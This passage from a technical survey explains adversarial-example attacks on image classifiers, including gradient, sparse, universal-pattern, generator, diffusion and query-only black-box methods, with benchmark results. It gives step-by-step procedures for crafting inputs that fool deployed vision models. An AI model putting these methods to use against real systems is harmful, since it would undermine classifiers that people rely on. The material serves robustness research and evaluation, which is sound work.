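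The constant c sets the trade-off between the two terms. If c is too small, the optimiser keeps the perturbation small but doesn't change the label. In the four-pixel example with dog as the target, this happens whenever c is below 0.0375. If c is too large, the label term dominates gradient descent, which tends to end with a longer perturbation than necessary. Carlini and Wagner therefore search for the smallest c that works. On MNIST, the resulting perturbation was within 5% of the best they could find for 70% of images, and within 30% for 98%.

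This search takes a lot of computation. The comparison of loss functions used 20 values of c, with 10,000 steps of Adam, a common optimiser, for each. That is 200,000 gradients per image, compared with one for FGSM and perhaps 20 for PGD. Most of those steps were a precaution, since 1,000 per value of c were usually enough to get within about 5% of the final result.

The attack keeps each pixel between 0 and 1 by writing it as ½(tanh(w) + 1) and optimising w, which can take any value. It then rounds the pixels to whole brightness levels so that the output is a valid image. Rounding can undo such a small perturbation, so Carlini and Wagner repair the image where necessary by adjusting one value at a time. This repair never failed in their tests.

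The ℓ∞ version needs a different penalty because the ℓ∞ norm depends only on the largest change. Gradient descent therefore shrinks one value while its neighbour grows, then alternates between the two. Carlini and Wagner instead penalise every change above a threshold τ, and lower τ by 10% each time all the changes are below it.

### Changing only a few values

In the four-pixel example, lowering only the first pixel by 0.16 also makes the classifier output dog, again by 0.16 to 0.14. The attacker can spread a change over the image or concentrate it in a few values. A sparse attack concentrates it by minimising the number of changed values (the ℓ0 norm) or keeping that number within a limit. The individual changes can then be large and may be visible as specks.

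Gradients can't directly minimize the number of changed values, because that number stays constant under small adjustments and then jumps. Checking every possible set of pixels would take too long, so attackers need a faster method.

*The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings* (Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues, 2015) describes an attack, usually known as JSMA, that changes a few pixels at a time. It computes the derivative of every output with respect to every pixel, then uses these derivatives to build a saliency map, which ranks pixels by how useful they are for reaching the target class. The version that Carlini and Wagner describe evaluates pixels in pairs. For each pair, α is the combined effect on the target's logit and β is the combined effect on all the other logits. The attack keeps only the pairs with α > 0 and β < 0, selects the one with the largest −αβ, pushes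 both pixels to an extreme value, and repeats.

On MNIST, JSMA made the classifier misclassify digits as a chosen target digit with 97.1% success. It changed 4.02% of the pixels on average (about 32 of 784) and took less than a second per image. Carlini and Wagner could not run it on ImageNet because searching all pairs of pixels takes about 2³⁶ operations at every step.

Their own ℓ0 attack works in the opposite direction, starting with every pixel free to change. It runs the ℓ2 attack, freezes the pixel that contributes least, and repeats both steps until the ℓ2 attack fails. On MNIST with random targets, it changed 16 pixels on average, compared with 45 for the better of two versions of JSMA. On ImageNet, it reached a random target for every image, changing 410 pixels on average.

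A newer attack replaces the count itself with something smooth. Cinà, Villani and colleagues (2024), in *σ-zero*, approximate the ℓ0 norm by

Σᵢ δᵢ² / (δᵢ² + σ), with σ = 0.001

A change of 0.5 counts as 0.996, a change of 0.1 as 0.91 and a change of 0.01 as 0.09. The sum of these counts has a useful gradient, so the attack can minimise it together with an untargeted margin loss. The attack adds a penalty of 1 to the margin loss while the label is still correct. It also divides this smooth count by the number of values in the image, so the count never exceeds 1 and changing the label takes priority. This removes the need for Carlini and Wagner's search over c.

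Used alone, the smooth count leaves tiny changes all over the image, so after each step σ-zero sets every change smaller than a threshold to zero. The threshold starts at 0.3. It rises whenever the current image fools the classifier, so that the attack changes fewer values, and falls otherwise. The attack runs for 1,000 steps and keeps the image that fools the classifier with the fewest changed values.

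Against an undefended ResNet-18 on ImageNet, σ-zero fooled the classifier on every image, with a median of five changed values and 1.18 seconds per image. The attack closest to it in sparsity needed seven values and 232 seconds, while a faster attack took 0.73 seconds but changed 12 values. σ-zero also needs little computation when the attacker only has to stay within a fixed limit on changed values and can stop early. With 100 values allowed on the same network, it succeeded on 99.7% of images after about 190 forward and backward passes on average, against 95.4% and 310 passes for the best competitor. Cinà and colleagues report that in 18 such comparisons across several datasets, σ-zero had a lower success rate than a competitor only once, by less than two percentage points.

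### Why do success rates on undefended models say so little?

In a benchmark with an ℓ∞ budget of 16/255, Wang and colleagues attacked an undefended ResNet-50 on 1,000 ImageNet images. FGSM fooled it on 49.2% of them. I-FGSM, with ten steps, fooled it on 99.6%, or all but four images, and most of the other iterated attacks scored between 97% and 100%. The same attacks' success rates vary widely when the examples have to fool a different network.

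*RLGPA* (Zhou, He and colleagues, 2026) ran two sparse attacks, σ-zero and PGD₀ (a sparse form of PGD), on 200 ImageNet images as reference points for its own query-based attack. When allowed to change 1% of an image's values, both also succeeded on every image in the untargeted setting.

The explanation is that the usual budgets are much larger than these attacks need. Carlini and Wagner measured the distance to a wrong label on Inception v3, letting each attack use whatever budget it required:

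| Attack | Norm | Untargeted: mean distance | Random target: success | Random target: mean distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | ℓ∞ | 0.004 | 2% | 0.064 |
| I-FGSM | ℓ∞ | 0.004 | 99% | 0.01 |
| Carlini and Wagner | ℓ∞ | 0.004 | 100% | 0.006 |
| DeepFool | ℓ2 | 0.91 | – | – |
| Carlini and Wagner | ℓ2 | 0.32 | 100% | 0.96 |

All the untargeted attacks succeeded on every image. An average distance of 0.004 is about one brightness level, whereas the usual budgets allow 8 or 16. Under those budgets, any attack that keeps following the gradient of an undefended network will almost always cross a decision boundary, even if it changes the image more than necessary, so success rates don't show which attacks are more efficient.

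When the target label was chosen at random, FGSM almost never produced it, even though Carlini and Wagner tried every step size, because one step in a fixed direction rarely ends in one particular class. Iterated attacks almost always produced the target label, but I-FGSM needed a perturbation more than 50% larger than Carlini and Wagner's attack did. DeepFool's untargeted perturbations were nearly three times as long as those from Carlini and Wagner's attack, so its estimate of the nearest boundary was fairly loose on this network.

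When Zhou and colleagues allowed changes to only 0.1% of an image's values, σ-zero still fooled ResNet-50 on every image, but PGD₀'s success rate dropped to 74%. When the attacks had to make the model predict a chosen class, σ-zero succeeded on 60.5% of images and PGD₀ on 1%. The published σ-zero attack is untargeted, so Zhou and colleagues extended it for this test.

Several recent benchmarks therefore compare attacks by the size of the perturbation each one needs when all are given the same amount of computation. *AttackBench* (2024) limits every attack to 2,000 forward and backward passes per image. Attacks that fix the maximum perturbation size ε in advance, such as PGD, must use some of these passes to search for the smallest ε that works, so they get fewer steps at each ε. The benchmark then takes the smallest perturbation that any attack found for each image and uses these to plot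 a combined curve of success against perturbation size. It scores each attack by how close its own curve is to the combined one.

The score depends on which attacks are in the pool, so adding a new attack can lower the scores of all the others. *Adversarial Frontiers* (2026) adds that an attack may come close to the best curve on one defended model and fall well short on another. It therefore divides a fixed number of passes among several Min Norm attacks instead of searching for a single best one, and looks for the division that gets closest to the combined best curve.

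## Can noise be made from fixed patterns or by a trained generator?

One fixed pattern can change a classifier's label on most ImageNet photographs, and a trained network can produce noise for a new image in a single pass. Both methods do most of their computation in advance, so each new image needs very little, but they usually require a larger perturbation. Most of the results below use ℓ∞ budgets of 10 to 16 brightness levels, whereas an untargeted attack fitted to one image often needs about one level. Diffusion models generate whole adversarial images without a perturbation budget.

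### One pattern for every image

A universal perturbation is a single pattern v that changes the classifier's label on most images when added to them. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016), in *Universal adversarial perturbations*, built such patterns out of DeepFool steps:

1. Start with v = 0 and a set of training images.
2. Take an image x and check whether x + v still gets the label that x got. If the label has changed, go on to the next image.
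3. If it hasn't, use DeepFool to find the smallest extra perturbation that pushes x + v across a boundary, and add it to v.
4. Project v back into the budget and take the next image.
5. Go through the set repeatedly until v changes the label on a chosen share of the images.

The patterns were computed from 10,000 training images with an ℓ∞ budget of 10/255. On 50,000 new ImageNet photographs, they changed between 77.8% (on the VGG-19 network) and 93.7% (on VGG-F) of the labels. This measure, the fooling rate, counts any change from the classifier's original label, even from a wrong label to the right one.

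A linear classifier with two classes shows how one pattern can work on many images. Its single boundary is flat, so the shortest path across it has the same direction for every image in a class. A deep network's boundaries are curved, so this direction could differ for each image. But Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues computed these directions for many images and found that most lie close to a low-dimensional subspace.

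They then tested the subspace on CaffeNet, using perturbations with an ℓ2 length of 2,000 on the 0–255 scale, or about five levels per value. Random noise of that length changed the label on 10% of images. A random direction within a 100-dimensional version of the subspace changed it on 38% of images not used to find the subspace, and the universal perturbation on 85%. The boundaries around different photographs therefore share directions. The universal perturbation outperforms a random direction in the subspace because the algorithm searches for a good one.

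Many different patterns work, since shuffling the training images produced new patterns nearly at right angles to each other. With a universal perturbation added, GoogLeNet gave images from most classes one of a few dominant labels, which suggests that the network responds more to the pattern than to the photograph. *Improving Generalization of Universal Adversarial Perturbation via Dynamic Maximin Optimization* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) cites later work that supports this reading, in which the photograph behaves somewhat like random noise once the pattern is added.

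Newer methods compute the pattern much as developers train a network, by taking gradient steps that raise the average loss over batches of images. Before each step, Zhang and colleagues make the task harder by slightly adjusting the network's weights and the images so that the network assigns higher confidence to its original labels. They then update the pattern against this harder version. With the same budget of 10/255, their patterns fooled five older networks on 92.9% to 98.4% of images, compared with 77.8% to 93.3% for the 2016 method.

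They report a much larger gap when the attacker has only 500 training images, with 88.1% on GoogLeNet against 15.9% for the 2016 method. The 15.9% may understate the older method's performance, since its inventors reported more than 30% with 500 images on the same network.

Universal perturbations can also fool networks other than the one they were computed on. A pattern computed on VGG-19 in 2016 changed the labels of 53.6% to 73.5% of images, depending on which of five other networks classified them. In *X-Transfer Attacks*, Huang, Erfani and colleagues (2025) obtained stronger results against CLIP models, which learn to match images with captions and can classify an image by comparing it with the name of each class. They optimised one pattern against a pool of 64 CLIP models, using 16 at each step and favouring those the pattern had fooled least.

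At a budget of 12/255, this pattern cut the ImageNet accuracy of nine models outside the pool by an average of 63.4% in relative terms, so a model that was 70% accurate would fall to about 26%. The average cut across eight datasets was 75.6%. A pattern computed on a single model cut ImageNet accuracy by only 31.2%, so most of the gain came from the size of the pool.

### Noise from a formula

An attacker may not need a model to prepare the pattern. Co, de Maupeou and Muñoz-González (2018), in *Procedural Noise Adversarial Examples for Black-Box Attacks on Deep Convolutional Networks*, noticed that universal perturbations look like procedural noise, the textures that graphics programs compute from short formulas. They tested two kinds of procedural noise, each with four parameters.

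Perlin noise assigns random directions to the points of a grid and blends smoothly between them. Co and colleagues passed the resulting value S through a sine function, sin(2πφS), which turns the smooth texture into bands. The parameters are the horizontal and vertical grid spacing, the number of layers of finer detail, and φ, which sets how close together the bands are. Gabor noise adds up copies of a small striped patch placed at random points. Its parameters are the patch's width, the spacing and angle of its stripes, and the number of directions they run in.

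They drew 1,000 patterns of each kind at random and added them to 5,000 ImageNet photographs with a budget of 16/255. For comparison, they used 10,000 random noise patterns that moved every value up or down by the full 16 levels. The table gives error rates on Inception v3.

| Noise | Median pattern | Best pattern | Images that at least one pattern fooled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 27.0% | 27.9% | 46.8% |
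| Gabor | 49.1% | 61.8% | 89.2% |
| Perlin | 57.7% | 73.2% | 93.6% |

These rates include the 22.3% of photographs the network already got wrong. If those stay wrong, a typical Perlin pattern fools the network on about 46% of the photographs it first got right, and typical random noise does so on about 6%.

The attacker can also choose the parameters separately for each image by querying the victim for its probabilities. On images the victim had classified correctly without noise, a search limited to 100 queries succeeded 91.6% of the time, and successful searches took seven queries on average. Allowing 1,000 queries raised success only to 92.8%, probably because four parameters can't describe the noise needed to fool the victim on the remaining images.

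The results also show that networks are sensitive to a pattern's spatial frequency, but no single frequency is the most harmful for every kind of pattern. Co and colleagues use "frequency" to mean how often edges follow one another across the image, which differs from its meaning in Fourier analysis. Wider stripes made Gabor noise more effective on every network, while narrower bands made Perlin noise more effective on the four networks without adversarial training.

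A fifth network, adversarially trained on gradient-based examples, was more vulnerable to coarse patterns. For Gabor noise on this network, the correlation between stripe spacing and attack success reached 0.90. Co and colleagues suggest, but did not directly test, that gradient attacks mostly produce fine-grained noise, so training on them does not protect against coarse noise. Coarse patterns are also easier for people to see at the same ℓ∞ budget, so the comparison with fine patterns is not quite equal.

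They suggest that such simple noise works because it sets off many low-level detectors at once. The early layers of image networks often learn filters that resemble Gabor patches. The wrong labels fit this explanation fairly well. For about 80% of the Perlin patterns, the most common wrong label covered no more than 10% of the images, whereas the optimised pattern on GoogLeNet drove most classes to a few labels. There were exceptions in which the pattern clearly resembled the wrong label. For example, 37.8% of the images fooled by one Gabor pattern were classified as "window screen".

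### Training a network to make the noise

Fixed patterns ignore the image they are added to. A generator is a neural network that takes an image x and a target label t and outputs a perturbation G(x, t) for that image. To train one, the attacker adds its output to a training image and feeds the sum to a surrogate classifier f, whose weights stay fixed. Training then solves

minimise the average of L(f(x + G(x, t)), t) over images x and targets t

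where L is usually cross-entropy. Back-propagation carries the gradient through the surrogate and into the generator's weights. After training, the attacker no longer needs the surrogate.

According to *Dual-Flow* (2025), early generators could target only one label each, so covering every ImageNet class would have required training 1,000 networks. Later generators receive the target as an input. C-GSP supplies it as a list of zeros with a single 1 at the target's position. CGNC supplies a list of numbers that CLIP computes from the class name. *AIM* (2025) uses a picture of the target class.

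Liu, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Target Label Conditioning in Adversarial Attacks*, argue that a plain list loses the spatial layout of the target's features. Their generator, 2D-TGAF, turns the label into a two-dimensional map:

1. Stable Diffusion 2, a text-to-image model, converts the name of the class into a 64 by 64 grid with four numbers at each position.
2. An encoder reduces the photograph to a set of feature maps at a quarter of its width and height, and another layer resizes the grid to match.
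3. Convolution and attention layers merge the two.
4. A decoder enlarges the result to the size of the photograph, giving one number o for each pixel value.

The perturbation is then δ = ε · tanh(o). Since tanh lies between −1 and 1, no value can exceed the budget. With ε at 16 levels, an output of 0.5 becomes a change of 7.4 levels and an output of 2 becomes 15.4. A generator can also clip its output at ±ε, but a clipped value has a zero gradient, so training stops adjusting it, whereas the gradient of tanh shrinks gradually.

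During training, 2D-TGAF also divides the noise into nine blocks of irregular size and blanks out two at random, so the remaining seven have to produce the target label.

Liu and colleagues trained the generator on Inception v3 with a budget of 16/255 and averaged the results over eight target classes. It produced the target label on 98.2% of images on Inception v3, and on 61.9% to 78.3% on six networks that it had not seen. The per-image attacks in the same comparison did about as well or slightly worse on Inception v3, but none exceeded 7% on any other network. (Wang and colleagues' benchmark compares generators with a wider range of transfer attacks.)

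The two-dimensional map explains only part of the result. When Liu and colleagues replaced it with CLIP's list of numbers, average success on the six unseen networks fell by about six percentage points. Replacing their masking with CGNC's version lowered average success by about nine points.

A generator can also do without labels. Lei, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Targeted Downstream-Agnostic Attack*, consider a victim who downloads a public encoder, a network that turns images into features, and trains a private classifier on top of it. The attacker has the encoder E but not the classifier. The attacker picks one picture xₜ of the desired class and trains the generator to minimise

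2‖E(x + δ) − E(xₜ)‖₂ + ‖δ‖₂

The first term makes the encoder's features match those of the chosen picture, and the second keeps the noise small. A clipping step then enforces the budget. If the features match, any classifier built on them should give both images the same label.

Lei and colleagues tested this attack on ten encoders trained on CIFAR-10. When the attacker's images and the victim's task both came from CIFAR-10, the attack produced the chosen label almost every time. When the victim's classifier classified a different set of animal pictures, the success rate averaged 60.8% and ranged from 21.2% to 98.3%, depending on the encoder.

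### Why does targeted noise contain features of its target?

When the noise is enlarged for viewing, noise aimed at "barometer" often contains dials and pointers, and noise aimed at "fig" contains rows of figs. One reason is that a generator is trained to produce the same label from thousands of unrelated photographs, so it can't rely on the quirks of any one of them. It does better by adding a pattern that pushes the surrogate toward the target label whatever else is in the picture.

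If different networks learn similar predictive patterns, as Ilyas and colleagues argue, noise that contains several complete features of a barometer is more likely to transfer to a network the attacker has never seen. In examples from Liu and colleagues, hiding the buttons on a trench coat made a ResNet-152 call it a lab coat, and adding more sea lion features to an image raised the predicted probability of "sea lion". These examples support the idea but are too few to measure how much it matters.

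Huang and colleagues found that as they added more surrogate models, their patterns became clearer to the human eye and succeeded more often. But the structure a person sees in a pattern is a poor guide to what the network detects. Many of the untargeted patterns against CLIP look like buildings mixed with nonsense lettering, yet CLIP models associated some of them with cheese.

### Whole images from diffusion models

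*ScoreAdv* (2025) notes that ℓp norms match human perception poorly, and some attacks drop the norm for this reason. These unrestricted attacks start without a photograph and generate a new picture that people should assign to one class and the victim classifier to another. Researchers first did this with generative adversarial networks, which learn to make images that a second network can't tell from real ones. Most recent attacks use diffusion models.

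A diffusion model learns to remove noise from images. To generate a picture of class y, it starts from pure random noise, x_T, and removes a little at each step until it reaches a clean image, x₀. Dai, Liang and Xiao (2023), in *AdvDiff*, leave the trained model as it is and add a push towards the attacker's label yₐ after each step:

x*ₜ₋₁ = xₜ₋₁ + s · σₜ² · ∇ log p_f(yₐ | xₜ₋₁)

Here p_f is the victim's probability for the attacker's label, σₜ² is the variance of the noise the sampler adds at that step, and s sets the strength of the push. This attack uses the same gradient as a targeted white-box attack, so it also needs the victim's weights.

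The term comes from Bayes' rule. The probability of a next image, given the attacker's label, is proportional to its probability under the diffusion model times p_f(yₐ | xₜ₋₁). The first factor is a bell curve with variance σₜ². If the logarithm of the second factor is roughly linear nearby, the product is a bell curve with the same variance and its centre shifted by σₜ² times that logarithm's gradient. Setting s to 1 gives exactly this shift, while larger values strengthen it and smaller ones weaken it.

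Dai and colleagues add a second kind of guidance. After generating an image, they compute the victim's gradient on it, use that gradient to shift the starting noise, and generate the image again. This helps because the first kind of guidance has little effect in the early steps, when the images are too noisy for the victim to classify reliably. They ran five rounds of this process on ImageNet.

AdvDiff succeeded in 99.8% of attacks on a ResNet-50 and took about nine seconds per image. When another diffusion model cleaned the images before classification, AdvDiff's success rate fell to 41.6%, compared with 22.2% for AutoAttack at an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255. AdvDiff had no such budget, so the gap doesn't show that it is the better optimiser. Its images transferred poorly, with success rates of 20.5% on ResNet-152 and 14.9% on Inception v3. An untargeted version raised these rates to 52.0% and 42.7%,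 but with worse image quality.

*NatADiff* (2025) offers a possible reason for the weak transfer. The victim's gradient tends to lead the sampler to ordinary adversarial examples, which differ imperceptibly from natural images. The result may be little more than a normal generated image with a small perturbation added.

Other successors mostly change the guidance. *VENOM* (2025) generates the image from a text prompt and adds momentum to the adversarial guidance. *DPAC* (2025) reduces the loss of image quality that comes with stronger guidance. It removes the part of the victim classifier's gradient that points along the diffusion model's score, the direction in which images become more or less probable. The rest of the gradient still changes the label.

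*Adversarial Diffusion Across Modalities* (2026), a survey, reports success rates near 100% for one diffusion attack against the leading models on RobustBench, a public ranking of defended classifiers. Those models are designed to resist perturbations whose norm stays within a fixed limit, so the success of an attack without that limit doesn't contradict their scores.

### Is the label still correct?

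A photograph altered within a small perturbation budget keeps its original label. A picture generated by a diffusion model has no original, so its "true" label is only the class the attacker requested. Meanwhile, the guidance pushes the picture towards another class. If it pushes too hard, the picture really does show that class, and the victim classifier labels it correctly.

The success rate doesn't reflect this problem. Suppose an attacker requests 1,000 pictures of mushrooms and the victim labels 998 of them as something else. If 100 of those 998 don't actually show mushrooms, only 898 are adversarial examples, but the reported rate is still 99.8%.

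Dai and colleagues call such cases flipped-label examples and found them often in attacks based on generative adversarial networks. They infer from image-quality scores that AdvDiff rarely produces them. One score, precision, estimates the share of generated images that resemble real ones. It fell from 0.94 to 0.90 when they added AdvDiff's guidance to a diffusion model, and from 0.95 to 0.81 when an older attack modified BigGAN, a generative adversarial network.

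Precision compares one collection of images with another and doesn't check whether each image shows its intended class, so a sharp, realistic image of the wrong class could score well. A more direct test would ask people who don't know the intended label to name what each image shows, and count a success only when their answer matches that label and the victim classifier's does not.

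## How does an attacker find the noise from the model's answers alone?

An attacker who can't see the victim's weights can submit slightly altered images and compare the answers. If the victim returns probabilities, each answer shows whether an alteration helped and by how much. If it returns only a label, most small alterations leave the answer unchanged, so the attacker usually starts from an image that already fools the victim and works back towards the original, which takes many more queries. In *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information*, targeted attacks on Inception v3 with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.05 took a median of 11,550 queries with all the probabilities and 2.7 million with the top label alone.

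### Estimating the gradient from scores

*Random Logit Scaling* (2026), a paper on defence, divides score-based attacks into those that estimate the gradient and those that search at random. The simplest estimate uses finite differences. Let f be the number the attacker wants to lower, such as the log-probability of the true label minus that of its strongest competitor. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *ZOO*, raise one pixel value by a small amount h, then lower it by h, and compute

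ĝᵢ = [f(x + heᵢ) − f(x − heᵢ)] / 2h

where eᵢ is 1 at position i and 0 everywhere else. In the four-pixel example, cat starts 0.30 ahead of dog. Raising the first pixel by 0.01 widens the lead to 0.32 and lowering it narrows the lead to 0.28, so the slope is 0.04/0.02, or 2. The attacker doesn't need the logits for this, because the difference between two log-probabilities equals the difference between the two logits.

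Measuring how one pixel value affects the model's answer takes two queries. Inception v3 takes images with 268,203 values, so a single gradient requires 536,406 queries, and an attack may need hundreds of gradients. ZOO therefore measures and updates only 128 values at a time. On ImageNet, it also optimises a small noise image of 32 by 32 pixels, which has only 3,072 values, and enlarges it to fit the photograph.

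On CIFAR-10, ZOO's untargeted attack always succeeded, and its perturbations were only about 11% longer than those of Carlini and Wagner's white-box attack. ZOO did less well on ImageNet, where it fooled Inception v3 on 88.9% of 150 images using up to 1,500 rounds, or 384,000 queries, per image. Its perturbations there were about three times as long as the white-box ones. Chen and colleagues also tried one deliberately difficult targeted attack, getting the model to classify an image of a bagel as a "grand piano". It first succeeded in round 15,227, after about 3.9 million queries.

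Natural evolution strategies (NES) measure slopes along random directions that involve every pixel. The 2018 paper estimates the gradient of the target label's probability P as

ĝ = (1 / 2nσ) Σᵢ [P(x + σuᵢ) − P(x − σuᵢ)] uᵢ

where each of the n directions uᵢ is a fresh image of Gaussian noise and σ sets how far the attacker moves along it. If moving along uᵢ raises the probability, the sum gains some of uᵢ, and if it lowers the probability, the sum gains some of the reverse. The attack then takes a PGD step using the signs of ĝ.

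The estimate is poor. With 50 directions, or 100 queries, on Inception v3, its cosine similarity with the true gradient is typically about √(50/268,203), or 0.014, where 1 is a perfect match. But the attacker can now move all the pixels at once, so small gains add up, as in the linear argument. The attack reached its target on 99.2% of images. An earlier version, *Query-efficient Black-box Adversarial Examples* (Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues, 2017), reported the same success rate with a mean of 24,780 queries, and 99.6% on CIFAR-10 with a mean of 4,910.

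### What the attacker knows about gradients in advance

NES treats the gradient as completely unknown. Ilyas, Engstrom and Mądry (2018), in *Prior Convictions*, proved that, on this assumption, its estimate is close to the best possible for the number of queries. They then improved on it by using two facts about image gradients, which they call priors:

- The gradient changes slowly during an attack. On ImageNet, gradients at successive steps had a cosine similarity of about 0.9.
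- Neighbouring pixels tend to have similar gradients, so the attacker can estimate one value for a whole square tile. Tiles of 10 by 10 pixels reduce the number of unknowns by a factor of 100.

Their attack, Bandits, keeps a running guess v at the gradient and corrects it a little in each round. (In a bandit problem, a player learns only the payoff of the option chosen.) A round has four steps:

1. Draw a random direction u, with one number per tile and colour.
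2. Query the image shifted slightly along v + δu, and again along v − δu, where δ is a small constant.
3. Move v towards whichever shift gave the higher loss, in proportion to the difference.
4. Move the image a short way along v, staying within the budget.

In untargeted ℓ∞ attacks on Inception v3 with a limit of 10,000 queries, NES failed on 22.2% of images and averaged 1,735 queries on the rest. Bandits failed on 4.6% and averaged 703 queries on the images where NES also succeeded. With the slow-change prior alone, Bandits failed on 11.6%, so the tiles accounted for much of the improvement.

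### Random search: SimBA and Square Attack

An attacker can also try changes without using the gradient and keep those that help. In *Simple Black-box Adversarial Attacks*, Guo, Gardner and colleagues (2019) reasoned that when a decision boundary is close, the exact direction taken toward it matters little. Their attack, SimBA, picks an unused direction at random from a fixed set and adds a small step along it. If the true label's probability falls, SimBA keeps the step. Otherwise it tries the opposite step, and if that doesn't help either, it moves on to another direction.

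SimBA's directions are all at right angles to each other, so after T accepted steps of length ε, the perturbation's length is always √T·ε. For example, 400 steps of 0.2 give a length of 4. The drawback, as Andriushchenko and colleagues point out, is that SimBA can never undo a bad step.

In the simplest version, each direction is one colour value of one pixel. SimBA-DCT uses smooth, low-frequency cosine waves instead. On an ImageNet photograph, adding or subtracting a random wave lowered the true label's probability 98% of the time, compared with 73% for a single pixel value. Against ResNet-50, SimBA-DCT averaged 1,283 queries and the pixel version 1,665, and both succeeded on about 98% of images. But smooth waves can't produce every perturbation. In targeted attacks, SimBA-DCT still failed on about 2.5% of images after 60,000 queries, while the pixel version succeeded on all of them.

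Square Attack uses larger changes. The ℓ∞ version proceeds as follows:

1. Cover the image with vertical stripes one pixel wide. In each stripe, shift each colour up or down by the full budget ε, at random.
2. Choose a square at a random position. For each colour, set the whole square to the original values plus ε or minus ε, again at random.
3. Query the result. Keep the new square only if the margin between the true class and its strongest competitor has shrunk.
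4. Repeat with smaller squares as the attack goes on, and stop as soon as the label changes.

Each of the first squares covers 5% of the image, and the attack halves this share eight times over 10,000 queries. On an image of 224 by 224 pixels, the side of the square shrinks from 50 pixels to 3.

Successful ℓ∞ perturbations usually change nearly every value by the full budget, so Square Attack only tries changes of that size. Each filter in a convolutional network processes a small block of neighbouring pixels, and a solid square fills more of these blocks than scattered pixels do. In Andriushchenko and colleagues' tests on ResNet-50, scattered pixels with independent signs took 401 queries on average, while solid squares took 73. Starting from stripes instead of random noise reduced the median number of queries from 26 to 11.

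At an ℓ∞ budget of 0.05 on Inception v3, Square Attack failed on 0.3% of images and averaged 197 queries, compared with 3.4% and 957 for Bandits. Its median against VGG-16 was one query, so the random stripes alone fooled the network on at least half of the images.

### Searching along the boundary with labels

In the four-pixel example, every finite-difference query returns "cat", so an attacker who sees only labels learns nothing from the queries. A small change is informative only at the decision boundary, where it can flip the label.

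*Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* (Brendel, Rauber and Bethge, 2017) introduced the Boundary Attack, the first such attack to work on ImageNet. It starts from random noise that the victim labels differently from the original photograph. A targeted attack starts from a picture of the target class instead. The attack takes a random step sideways, keeping the same distance from the original photograph, then a small step towards it. It keeps the move if the image still fools the victim.

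The attack also uses the labels to adjust the size of its steps. If the boundary is nearly flat over the length of a step, about half of the sideways steps should stay on the misclassified side. The attack shortens its steps when that share falls well below half and lengthens them when the share is higher.

With enough queries, this random walk finds very small perturbations. Against ResNet-50, their median length was about 0.12, compared with 0.11 for DeepFool and 0.18 for Carlini and Wagner's attack, both of which use gradients. Carlini and Wagner had found that their attack did better than DeepFool. It may have done worse here because Brendel and colleagues ran it with its default settings.

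*HopSkipJumpAttack* (2019) replaces most of the random walk with an estimated direction. Each iteration has three parts:

1. Search the line between the current image and the original by repeated halving until the attack reaches the boundary.
2. Submit B copies of the boundary image with a little random noise uᵦ added to each. Record φᵦ = +1 for each copy that fools the victim and −1 for each that doesn't, and compute ĝ = (1/B) Σ φᵦuᵦ. This average points roughly straight out of the boundary, into the misclassified region.
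3. Step in that direction, which gives the next halving search room to end closer to the original.

The second part uses most of the queries. *PopSkipJump* (2021), which adapts the attack to classifiers whose answers vary at random, gives the standard settings. These settings imply about 26 halvings per search for an image with 150,528 values. The number of noisy copies grows with the square root of the iteration number, so an attack that starts with 100 copies uses 1,000 in its hundredth iteration. According to *Back in Black*, HopSkipJump found smaller perturbations than the Boundary Attack and an attack called Opt.

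Opt and its successor Sign-OPT search over directions instead of images. For a direction θ, g(θ) is the distance from the original image to the boundary along θ. *Boosting Ray Search Procedure of Hard-label Attacks with Transfer-based Priors* (2025) notes that labels are hard to optimise because they change abruptly at the boundary. The distance g generally varies smoothly, so the attacker can search for the direction that makes it smallest.

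Opt measures the slope of g by finite differences, and each value of g requires its own halving search. Sign-OPT checks only whether g goes up or down, which takes one query instead of a whole search. It tilts the direction slightly, to θ + εu, and submits the image at the old distance g(θ) in that direction. If the image fools the victim, the boundary is nearer in the new direction. Sign-OPT repeats this for many random tilts, adds them up with a plus or minus sign set by each answer, and uses the sum to adjust θ. *ADBA* (2024) uses even fewer queries by comparing two directions at the same distance. If only one of the two images fools the victim, its direction is better, so the attacker doesn't need to locate either boundary exactly.

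### Why does a label buy less progress?

At the decision boundary, an attacker who sees only labels loses little compared with one who sees scores. Scores give the slope along a random direction, while a label shows only whether that slope is positive or negative. If both attackers test the same number of directions, and that number is much smaller than the number of pixel values in the image, the gradient estimate from labels is about 80% (√(2/π)) as well aligned with the true gradient as the estimate from scores.

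The attacker needs many queries to reach the boundary and more to return to it after each step. When a step is rejected, the attacker learns only that the image went too far, not whether it nearly worked. The search also starts with a very large perturbation and has to shrink it, whereas a score-based attack can start at the photograph and stop at the first success.

Reconstructing a score from labels takes even more queries. The label-only attack in the 2018 paper, which took 2.7 million queries, adds random noise to many copies of the image and uses the share labelled as the target in place of a probability. With 50 copies, this share has a standard error of up to 0.07, which can hide small improvements. Reducing the error to 0.001 could take 250,000 copies. Another attack in the paper, which uses the top label and its probability, took a median of 49,624 queries and succeeded on 93.6%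 of images, compared with 90% for labels alone. It needs more queries than the attack that uses all the probabilities because it must keep the target as the top label throughout.

Guo and colleagues compared attacks of both kinds on untargeted ImageNet tasks, mostly against ResNet-50. They took the figures for the Boundary Attack and Opt from earlier work.

| Attack | What the attacker sees | Average queries | Average ℓ2 length | Success rate |
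|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boundary Attack | label | 123,407 | 5.98 | 100% |
| Opt | label | 71,100 | 6.98 | 100% |
| NES | scores | 28,174 | 8.27 | 85.4% |
| Bandits | scores | 5,251 | 5.00 | 80.5% |
| SimBA | scores | 1,665 | 3.98 | 98.6% |
| SimBA-DCT | scores | 1,283 | 3.06 | 97.8% |

The Boundary Attack starts from an image that already fools the victim model, so it can't fail unless the experimenter also limits the distance from the original image. The 100% success rates are therefore not evidence of strength. The attack's query count depends on when the experimenter decides the perturbation is small enough.

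### Changing only a few values

The one-pixel attack uses the model's scores and describes each candidate change with five numbers, two for a pixel's position and three for its new colour. Each query shows how much one candidate lowers the true label's probability, or raises the target's. The attack searches by differential evolution, which keeps a population of candidates and makes new ones by adding the difference between two of them to a third. A new candidate replaces an old one if it does better.

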